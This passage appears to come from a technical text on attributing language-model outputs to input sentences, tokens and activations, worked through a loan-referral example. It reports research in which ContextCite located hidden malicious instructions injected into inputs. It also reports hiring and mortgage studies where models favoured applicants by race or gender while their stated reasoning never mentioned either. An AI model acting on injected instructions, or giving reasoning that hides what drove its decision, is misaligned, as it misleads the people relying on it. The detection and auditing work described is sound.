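The methods that need many model calls are sometimes unnecessary. If each sentence of the loan note shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount regardless of the others, leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME without a penalty would all give the same attributions. The attributions in the table would then imply log-odds of 1.18 for the empty note, a probability of 0.77, which one extra call on the empty note can check. A very different result would prove that the sentences interact, but interactions can cancel, so a match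 would not rule them out.

### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose the note has a fifth sentence, E: "Our records also show one missed payment in the spring." The probability of "refer" is 0.90 if the note contains A, E or both, and 0.60 if it contains neither.

Leave-one-out gives A an attribution of zero because deleting A while keeping E doesn't change the odds of "refer". E gets zero for the same reason. These attributions imply that the missed payment is irrelevant, yet deleting both sentences would cut the odds from 9 to 1.5. Shapley values handle this case better. A adds 1.79 to the log-odds in the half of the orders where it comes before E and nothing in the other half, so A and E each get about 0.90.

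Leave-one-out can also overstate the sentences' combined effect. If the model leaned towards "refer" only when both sentences were present, deleting either would remove the whole effect of 1.79. Leave-one-out would then credit each sentence with 1.79, for a total of 3.58.

Such interactions are common in real inputs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* gives the example of two clinical warning signs that would each justify immediate treatment. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scored the roles in a team of language models. In one case with no duplicated roles, the estimated Shapley values for the three roles were 3, 11 and 0, while the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0.

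Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) disagree that a repeated sentence should get a share. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, they worry that crediting each copy makes it look as if several independent sources supported the answer. Their score measures only the information that a part adds to all the others, so exact duplicates both get zero. This seems inconsistent with their opening example, in which two people give the same directions and the first should get most of the credit. Zeros for both sentences would also hide from the loan applicant that the missed payment counted against her, which she needs to know, especially if the record is wrong. The worry about false corroboration is reasonable, but grouping A and E and deleting them together deals with it more directly.

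Grouping requires someone to notice the repetition. The nearby-sentences version of Shapley values also fails if E is far from A in a long file, because it never deletes the two together and so gives both zero. Scoring coarse parts first has a similar weakness, because a redundant sentence that scores zero in the first round is left out of the second.

Worse, a language model can often produce a fact from its training even after that fact is deleted from the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can distinguish claims that came from the supplied documents from those that came from the model's memory. It used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Removing all the documents at once did somewhat better, at 0.619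 to 0.751, which suggests that redundancy among the documents was only part of the problem.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to the same problem. It discards the negative attributions, turns the rest into shares of the total, and counts a passage as used if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of passages. But the largest share is always at least $1/k$, so if any passage has even a tiny positive effect, perhaps from noise, the rule counts at least one passage as used. Requiring a minimum effect size would fix this.

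### Longer answers and ContextCite

An answer of several words also has a log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To measure how much an input sentence contributed to a paragraph the model has already written, engineers delete the sentence and recompute the log-probability of the same paragraph, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide this sum by the number of tokens, which makes scores comparable between answers of different lengths without changing how the input sentences rank for any one answer.

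This requires more from an API than the one-word case. The API has to score text the customer supplies, but many chat interfaces return log-probabilities only for text the model has just generated. A short list of likely tokens is also poorly suited, because the original next word may drop off the list after a deletion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this measure only where they have logits for the full vocabulary.

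Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a number of random versions of the input, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, compute the probability $p$ of the original response and convert it to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of that response against all others. (For the one-word loan answer this equals $\ell$.)
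3. Fit a linear formula with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and use the remaining weights as attributions.

The method is essentially LIME with equal weights for all versions. The penalty lets it work with few versions, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, but only with the logarithm of the text's length. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

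Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and attribution from attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Texts in one dataset averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many calls as ContextCite. Weighting the versions equally also identified more influential sentences than using KernelSHAP's weights, particularly with few versions.

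They also used it to find malicious instructions hidden in a text. The hidden instruction got the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks, in 90 of 91 successful attacks from an automated method on Llama-3-8B, and in 85% of 22 optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini. Deletion is well suited to finding an instruction that takes over the response, because such an instruction is usually in one place and has a large effect.

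Redundancy is harder for ContextCite, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected. In the example with A and E, a linear fit without the penalty gives each sentence 0.90, the same as its Shapley value, but misses all four measured log-odds by 0.45. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few versions out of the fit and checking how well the formula predicts them. This check would catch the failure, and it should be routine because it takes only a few calls. *Cited but Unused* ran ContextCite on one model with 64 versions per claim, and ContextCite scored 0.507, indistinguishable from guessing.

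Attribution also fails when one part of the response follows from another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source supports both sentences, but the second gets no attribution because the first already supplies the year. A loan decision that follows the model's own working has the same problem, so the engineers would have to let the model write new working for each version of the note.

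Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) reuses stored calculations between versions of the input, scores large parts before small ones, and uses a smaller model in place of the large one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that a fixed number of calls can estimate every leave-one-out value to a given accuracy, however long the input is, if the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts fade out. Their algorithm needs gradients, so it does not work through an API. They tested it on a small Llama model with 12 passages, and acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn may be faster at this size.

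### The objection from unnatural inputs

Every method so far runs the model on altered texts that nobody wrote. When a sentence is removed, the model's output may change because of the gap as well as the missing fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

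The loan note has this flaw because sentence A introduces "the applicant" and sentence C calls her "she". Deleting A removes the mention of the missed payment, but it also leaves "she" with no one to refer to. Some of the 1.79 may therefore come from the note being confusing rather than from the loss of the missed payment.

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* observes that replacing a sentence avoids the gap but changes what the attribution measures. "The applicant made every payment last spring" reads naturally, but it adds a point in her favor, so the result would combine the effects of removing bad evidence and adding good evidence. "The applicant visited the branch last spring" is closer to neutral. The engineers could try several neutral replacements, and if A's attribution stays between, say, 1.5 and 2, the broken reference had little effect.

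The model gave "refer" a probability of 0.60 when the sentence was deleted, and that measurement is valid even if the remaining text is odd. The objection might still undermine the conclusion that the missed payment raised the odds sixfold, which assumes that the deletion changed nothing else. That assumption is fairly safe for whole sentences in a short note, since plenty of real notes mention no missed payment. It is weaker for single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their linear formula predicted the effects of deleting words less well than those of deleting sentences, and suggest that the stronger dependencies between words may be one reason.

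LIME, ContextCite and Shapley values are more exposed to this objection than leave-one-out is. They can detect redundancy only because they delete many sentences at once, and a note missing half its sentences looks less like a real note than one missing a single sentence. For the loan, a sensible compromise is to delete each sentence on its own, plus any pairs that seem to state the same fact. With five sentences, testing all the single and pair deletions would take 15 calls, plus one for the full note.

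### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, to a conventional credit-risk model. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

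The example with A and E suggests that attributions can disagree without being arbitrary. Leave-one-out correctly gives A zero, the effect of deleting it from this note, and Shapley values correctly give it 0.90, its average effect over many partial notes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output number and remove parts in the same way. Many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

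Some experimental evidence suggests that the methods measure different things. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models to give explanations that agreed better with attribution scores. Training on LIME scores improved agreement with LIME, but training on either LIME or gradient-based scores did little to improve agreement with the other method.

This defence leaves the bank several true answers to choose from, and it could pick whichever makes its application look best. Choosing the method, units and scale before seeing any results would prevent that. Leave-one-out suits an applicant's question about whether the outcome would have been different without a particular sentence. If she asks what counted against her, Shapley values are better because they still give the missed payment its weight when the file mentions it twice.

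## Attribution from token embeddings and internal activations

A bank that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own hardware can compute gradients, which score every token at once, in addition to altering the loan note and measuring the change in log-odds. It can also inspect the activations through which the missed payment leads to the word "refer".

### Why gradients work on embeddings

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which text does not allow. The engineers can replace "missed" with "made", but no token lies a hundredth of the way between the two. Their embeddings, however, are lists of numbers, and the network can process any blend of them. Software can therefore differentiate the log-odds, $F$, with respect to each coordinate of each token embedding $x_t$.

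In gpt-oss-120b this gives 2,880 numbers per token. The simplest way to turn them into one score is gradient-times-input, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses as one of its comparison methods. It multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$g_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, computes the gradients for all tokens at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for running the model forward.

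The gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a toy model has two inputs, each with a one-number embedding, that both report the missed payment. Its output is $F = \min(1, e_1 + e_2)$, so either report is enough. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either number changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore zero, and gradient-times-input gives both reports a score of zero. Leave-one-out failed in the same way when sentences A and E both recorded the missed payment.

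### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with such flat regions by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path is a straight line to the input $x$ from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, often a vector of zeros. The attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

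and a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the toy model, the output rises during the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is flat afterwards, so each report gets 0.5.

These attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions still add up to roughly this difference, and using more points if they don't.

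A second toy model shows how the two methods differ when evidence counts only in combination. Let $F = e_1 e_2$, with the input at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). The gradient at the input is (3, 2), so gradient-times-input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. These add up to 12, twice the actual output. For integrated gradients, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$:

$$\text{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$$

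The total is 6, which equals $F$. Shapley values would also be 3 and 3, but the two methods can differ. For $F = \min(e_1, e_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $e_1$ because it is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but that does not make it the better method in practice. Liu and colleagues ranked the tokens of 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient-times-input caused a clearly larger fall in six of twelve combinations of model and dataset, integrated gradients did in one, and the two methods were practically tied in the other five. Yet *GrAInS*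 (2025), which used attributions to decide how to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable method it tried. The engineers would have to run a deletion test on their own model to know which to use.

Liu and colleagues also proposed scores that do not depend on any particular answer. One of these, Temperature Scope, measures how strongly each input token affects the sharpness of the whole probability distribution, and so shows which parts of the input affected the model's confidence. The best of their scores beat the established gradient methods in ten of the twelve combinations.

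### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compare the note with the baseline, so a different baseline gives different attributions. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from 3 and 3 to 1.5 and 4.5. The output is zero at both baselines, so both pairs add up to 6 and the completeness check can't be used to choose between them.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They acknowledged that no real text corresponds to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects that a model trained to predict the next token never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model it describes learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding does represent missing information at a position,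 but GPT-style models have no such embedding.

The engineers could instead use a real sentence as the baseline. "The applicant visited the branch last spring" has the same number of words as sentence A, which helps because the path connects the two texts position by position. The attributions would then explain why "refer" is more likely for this note than for one that mentions a visit. The points along the path would still be blends that match no text, but both ends would be ordinary sentences.

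### Reading, submitting and differentiating embeddings

A provider that offered "access to embeddings" might let customers read the vectors, submit altered ones, or obtain gradients. These are very different offers.

Reading the vectors explains little, because the embedding of "payment" is the same whether the model goes on to answer "refer" or "approve". A customer could find out which words have similar embeddings, but not what the network does with them. (The text embeddings that providers already sell do not offer even this.)

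Submitting altered vectors is much more useful, provided the API also returns log-probabilities. A customer can then estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each coordinate slightly in turn and dividing the change in $F$ by the size of the step. A single backward pass gives the same numbers, but finite differences take 409,600 extra evaluations for 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, or nearly five days at one per second.

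There is a shortcut for customers who only want one score per token. Gradient-times-input depends on the slope in a single direction, along the token's own embedding, so it is enough to stretch that embedding by a small factor $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} \approx \frac{F(\ldots, (1+\varepsilon)x_t, \ldots) - F(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

This takes 100 extra evaluations instead of 409,600. Integrated gradients with 20 points on the path would take about 2,000. Dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ magnifies the server's rounding errors, so the estimates would be noisier than true gradients.

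A provider could supply gradients without releasing the weights. It would run the backward pass itself and return either all 409,600 numbers or only the 100 token scores.

### What activations add

Input attributions leave out what happens between the embeddings and the answer. Researchers study that part of the computation with several methods, each of which supports a different claim.

| Method | Input | Output | Claim it supports |
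|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The vector at one position after a chosen layer | Scores for every possible next token | The vector already favors this answer |
| Direct logit attribution | What each component adds at the last position | Each component's share of the log-odds | The component directly pushes towards this answer |
| Probe | Activations from many labelled examples | A classifier for some property | The activations contain information about the property |
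| Activation patching | Two versions of the prompt and a chosen component | The change in the answer when the component's activation is swapped | The component affects this answer |
| Sparse features | Activations from a large body of text | A dictionary of recurring patterns, and the ones active on this note | The pattern is present; ablation can show whether it matters |

The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as if that layer were the last. With gpt-oss-120b, the engineers might see "approve" ranked highest at layer 20 and "refer" ranked above it by layer 30. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the intermediate predictions of the early model GPT-2 approached its final answer fairly steadily. But the lens can be biased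 towards certain words until the end of a network, and the tuned lens adds a trained correction for this.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on models that were counting characters. It applied the lens before the attention block and again before the feedforward block in each layer, to find where the models suppressed the correct count. Being able to read an answer from a layer's activations doesn't prove that later layers use it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes this limit in its own results, and therefore also intervenes on the same activations.

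The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, so direct logit attribution can split the log-odds among them. The split is exact if the engineers hold the final rescaling at its value for this note. It counts only direct effects, so an early head that passes information about the missed payment to a later block might have a direct contribution near zero even though the answer depends on that head. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, covers related work that translates the output of single heads into vocabulary scores.

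A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on a model's intermediate activations to predict whether it would choose a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". Most probes' predictions closely matched the model's eventual choices. The activations therefore contained information about the coming answer, but a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

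Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The engineers run the model on the original note and on a version with a neutral sentence in place of sentence A, and store the activations from both. They then rerun the original note, replacing one attention head's activation with the one from the neutral version. Suppose the neutral sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.60, and patching that one head lowers them to 1.00. The head then accounts for 1.20 of the total effect of 1.60, at least when patched alone.

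*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) points out that patching needs one forward pass per component, and that fully accounting for how $n$ components interact would need $2^n$ passes. Gradients can estimate the effect of every patch in one backward pass, but the estimates can be wrong. Arora and colleagues instead trained a ranking of components directly to preserve the model's behaviour. It scored 5.6 on a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, while the next best entry scored 1.95. The margin suggests that the usual methods miss a lot even when every activation is available.

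Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Poché and colleagues describe four steps: collect activations, learn the dictionary, label its entries, and estimate how much each entry matters to the output. The labels are interpretations, often written by another language model, so an entry labeled "late payment" may not track late payments well. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested importance by ablation in a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing the features they had traced changed the model's output probabilities much more than removing random features.

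Attention weights are the easiest activations to display, but they are a weak guide to what causes a prediction. A weight measures how much one position draws on another, not how that information affects the log-odds. Gradients are not always better. In *ICE* (2026), which tests how faithful attributions are, gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for one model on French text, but gradients scored 80.4% and attention 82.7% for another model on German text.

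### Race in hiring and mortgage decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés with names varied to signal race and gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favoring Black over White candidates and women over men.

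The models' explanations did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three hosted models that showed a significant disparity and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which another hosted model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either.

Text-only access was enough to find the disparity, because comparing decisions on paired résumés requires no internals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates a similar search for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. Paired outputs reveal less about how an influence works. Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added one line about an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse,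 but they could have been responding to the colleges' prestige or location instead of race.

To separate these explanations, Karvonen and Marks used the activations of four open-weight models. On a separate synthetic dataset, they subtracted the average activation for one racial group from the average for the other, which gave a direction $u$ for race. They did the same for gender. While the model read the résumés, they moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along each direction:

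$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

In the college test and in another with a highly selective employer, this edit reduced differences of up to 7.6 points to below 2.5 in most cases. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the reduction, because their scores on a broad knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points and their average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that much of the college effect depended on a representation of race, although the direction might also capture traits that the models associate with race. The evidence of unspoken bias comes from hosted models, but nobody outside the providers could edit those models' activations, so the evidence about how the bias arises inside a model comes from open-weight models.

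Internal activations can also reveal a signal that has no visible effect on decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of White or Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. Adding this difference to the activations in certain middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with White-associated names into denials. Tripathy and Buckmann did not find any feature for race using sparse autoencoders.

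This proves that the signal can change a decision, not that it changed any of the original ones. The near-total reversal took 40 times the average difference, far more than a name would normally produce. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so they were still smaller after being multiplied by the same factor.

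Their search for harmful prompts is more relevant to a bank. One prompt led the model to approve 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. This gap is not very surprising, because the prompt told the model to consider names. A bank using such a prompt could detect the gap by comparing paired applications, without access to the activations. The internal signal is still a useful warning that equal approval rates under one prompt may not hold under another.

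### The impossibility theorem

Even with full access to a model, users may not be able to learn what they want to know from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods may do no better than guessing when used for a common purpose, predicting how the output would respond if a feature changed.

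The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
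- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and have simple bends outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

Take any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, both for the least favorable model. The theorem states that

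$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$. Suppose two models' outputs both go from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, but one is still rising at the input while the other has passed its peak and is falling. Both attributions are 6, so they cannot show whether increasing the feature further would raise the output. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because it has opposite signs in them, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

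The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. They did not test language models, so we don't know how often integrated gradients would mislead the bank.

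The theorem as stated does not cover whole sentences, because keeping or deleting a sentence is not a continuous change. The same mismatch can still occur, since one could not tell from the Shapley values of 0.90 for sentences A and E that deleting either one alone would change nothing.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, because it produces only a ranking and lets the user choose the objective. However, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use such features differently.

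As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect over 90% of the models that were sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false positives, provided the output could not change too abruptly. Such a test uses only the model's outputs, so a customer with log-probabilities could run it without gradients or activations.

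## Attribution from output text alone

A bank whose application runs on GPT-6 Astra gets neither log-probabilities nor gradients. Its engineers can still delete sentences from a loan note, but each call returns only text, and attribution requires a numerical score for each sentence. They can get one by measuring how much the output text changes, or by repeating the same call many times and counting how often each answer appears.

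### Scoring the change in a text

A scalarizer is a function that turns output text into a number. Suppose the bank also has the model summarise each loan file. The engineers delete a sentence from the file, ask for a new summary, and use a scalarizer to measure how much it differs from the original. The more the summary changes, the higher the deleted sentence's attribution.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built their framework, MExGen, around this idea. The version they published in 2025 compares five scalarizers that need only text:

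| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the two outputs |
| BERT | How well the individual tokens of the two outputs match, using vectors that reflect each token's context |
| BART | How probable a second model finds the original output after reading the new one |
| SUMM | Almost the same as BART, reconstructed from code in the SHAP software library |
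| Log NLI | The log-odds that one output logically follows from the other |

The models behind these scalarizers have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they add little to the cost of calling the model under study.

MExGen feeds the resulting numbers to leave-one-out, C-LIME (its version of LIME that needs fewer model calls) or L-SHAP (its version of Shapley values that varies only nearby parts). For all three, the number of model calls is proportional to the number of parts. C-LIME and L-SHAP did only slightly better than leave-one-out when Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the top-ranked parts of news articles that Llama-3-8B had summarised. On their measure of how much the summary changed, C-LIME scored 22.4, L-SHAP 22.2 and leave-one-out 22.1.

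Monteiro Paes and colleagues also checked the scalarizers against log-probabilities on two models whose logits they could read: DistilBART, which summarised news articles, and Flan-T5-Large, which answered questions about short passages. The rank correlation between text-only and log-probability attributions was between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on the scalarizer, algorithm and model. The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with one another, at 0.63 to 0.95. They describe some text-only explanations as close to those from log-probabilities, which seems generous when the best correlation is 0.58.

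The correlations may understate how useful the text-only scores are. For Flan-T5-Large, the rank correlations were only 0.37 to 0.47, but the cosine similarities between the same scores were 0.77 to 0.86. The text-only and log-probability scores probably matched on the few words with large scores and differed in how they ordered the many words with small ones. In a deletion test, removing the words that C-LIME ranked highest with the BERT scalarizer lowered the log-probability of the original answer more than removing those chosen by PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library that had used the log-probabilities themselves. So a better algorithm can make up for missing probabilities, at least for the highest-ranked words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues still recommend log-probabilities wherever they are available, because those attributions did well whichever measure the test used.

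In the DistilBART experiments, the BART and SUMM scalarizers had the lowest correlations with DistilBART's own log-probabilities (0.40 to 0.46), even though both used DistilBART as their second model. This is probably because they measure how probable the original summary is given the new summary, whereas the log-probability attribution depends on how probable the original summary is given the altered article.

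DistilBART has 306 million parameters and Flan-T5-Large has 770 million, and both are several years old. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how accurate text-only attributions would be for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

A scalarizer doesn't help with the loan decision, because the model answers "refer" to all five versions of the note. Asking for a paragraph of explanation along with the label would give the scalarizer something to compare, but it would inflate the attribution of sentence B. Deleting B would remove the words "delivery van" from the explanation, so B would score high even though it barely affects the decision. A scalarizer that compares whole texts measures influence on the wording, which is the right quantity for a summary but not for a label.

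In some applications, the model's output is already a number. *Shapley in Context* (2026) discusses credit scoring and fraud detection, where the output can be a measure of risk and Shapley values can divide it among the parts of the input. If the loan model returned a risk score of 72 for the full note and 55 without sentence A, A's leave-one-out attribution would be 17 points. The engineers would not need a scalarizer, but they would have to trust that the score is meaningful.

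### Explanations that look faithful

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked people which explanations seemed most faithful. They recruited machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept the responses of 88. Each participant read news articles with DistilBART's summaries and compared two ways of highlighting the phrases with the highest attributions, one based on the BERT scalarizer and the other on log-probabilities. Participants judged the BERT highlighting the better explanation of how the model had produced the summary in 57% of the comparisons, against 35% for log-probabilities, and preferred it by 64% to 31%.

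Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study can't support that conclusion, because participants couldn't see what the model had used and could only judge whether the highlighted phrases looked like a sensible source for the summary. The BERT scalarizer rewards matching words, so it may well highlight phrases that look sensible. If a model relied on something strange, such as a sentence's position in the article, a faithful explanation would look worse to a reader than an unfaithful one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perception and that their deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. The margin was also thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the 57% ran from 50% to 65%.

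User studies of later tools have the same limitation. Boyle (2025), in *CafGa*, reports that participants found explanations more useful when people could choose how to divide up the text than when MExGen or PartitionSHAP did it automatically. This finding is useful to interface designers, but it is not evidence about what determined the output.

### Counting answers

For a label, the more direct approach is to send the same note many times and count how often the model answers "refer". If the answers are independent draws, the share of "refer" answers approaches the probability of "refer" as the number of calls grows.

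The number of calls needed depends on the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the probability of "refer" for the original note and $q$ its probability after a deletion. To tell the two apart, the engineers need roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

calls for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the deletion has no effect, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real effect of this size four times out of five. For the loan note, where leave-one-out with log-probabilities took five calls in all, the formula gives:

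| Sentence removed | P(refer) | Calls per version, counting answers | Calls per version, with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed payment | 0.60 | 29 | 1 |
| C: nine years in the same job | 0.96 | 280 | 1 |
| B: delivery van | 0.88 | 3,800 | 1 |

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it. Sentence D has no effect, so more calls could only lower the limit on how large its effect might be. Testing all five versions enough to detect B's effect would take about 19,000 calls, or more than five hours at one call per second.

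Measuring an effect also takes more calls than detecting it. With 29 calls per version, A's attribution in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.73, so an estimate of 1.79 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,500 calls per version. If the engineers test four sentences at the 5% level, they have a substantial chance of at least one false alarm. They can correct for this by dividing the 5% by four, which raises the requirement for A from 29 calls per version to 41.

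A different design saves many of these calls when the input is long. The engineers delete a different random selection of sentences in every call, and then compare all the calls that kept a given sentence with all those that dropped it. Every call then provides information about every sentence. For a file of 20 sentences at 280 calls per version, leave-one-out needs 5,880 calls, while the random design needs roughly 560 if the effects simply add up. As with LIME, the price is that the result describes a sentence's average effect over many mutilated files, which may differ from its effect in the file that the bank received. (The engineers could also run the tests on a cheaper open model, but they would then be explaining that model.)

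### Answers that never appear

In 29 calls on the original note, there is a 5% chance that "approve" never comes up, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. The estimated probability of "approve" would then be zero and the log-odds infinite. The engineers can still set a limit. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ calls is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives approximately

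$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 calls with no "approve", its probability is at most about 1%, and the log-odds of "refer" are at least ln 99, or 4.6. If deleting sentence A then brings the log-odds down to 0.4, A's attribution is at least about 4.2.

A short list of log-probabilities can set such a limit with far fewer calls. One call can show that the log-odds of "refer" are at least 12, whereas reaching the same limit by counting would take nearly 500,000 calls. A bank that wants to know whether its model would ever give a rare and harmful answer needs this kind of limit, and a few hundred clean test runs are weaker evidence than they might appear.

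### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting them doesn't work. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, combine sampling with a text comparison. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, scores each word of a prompt as follows:
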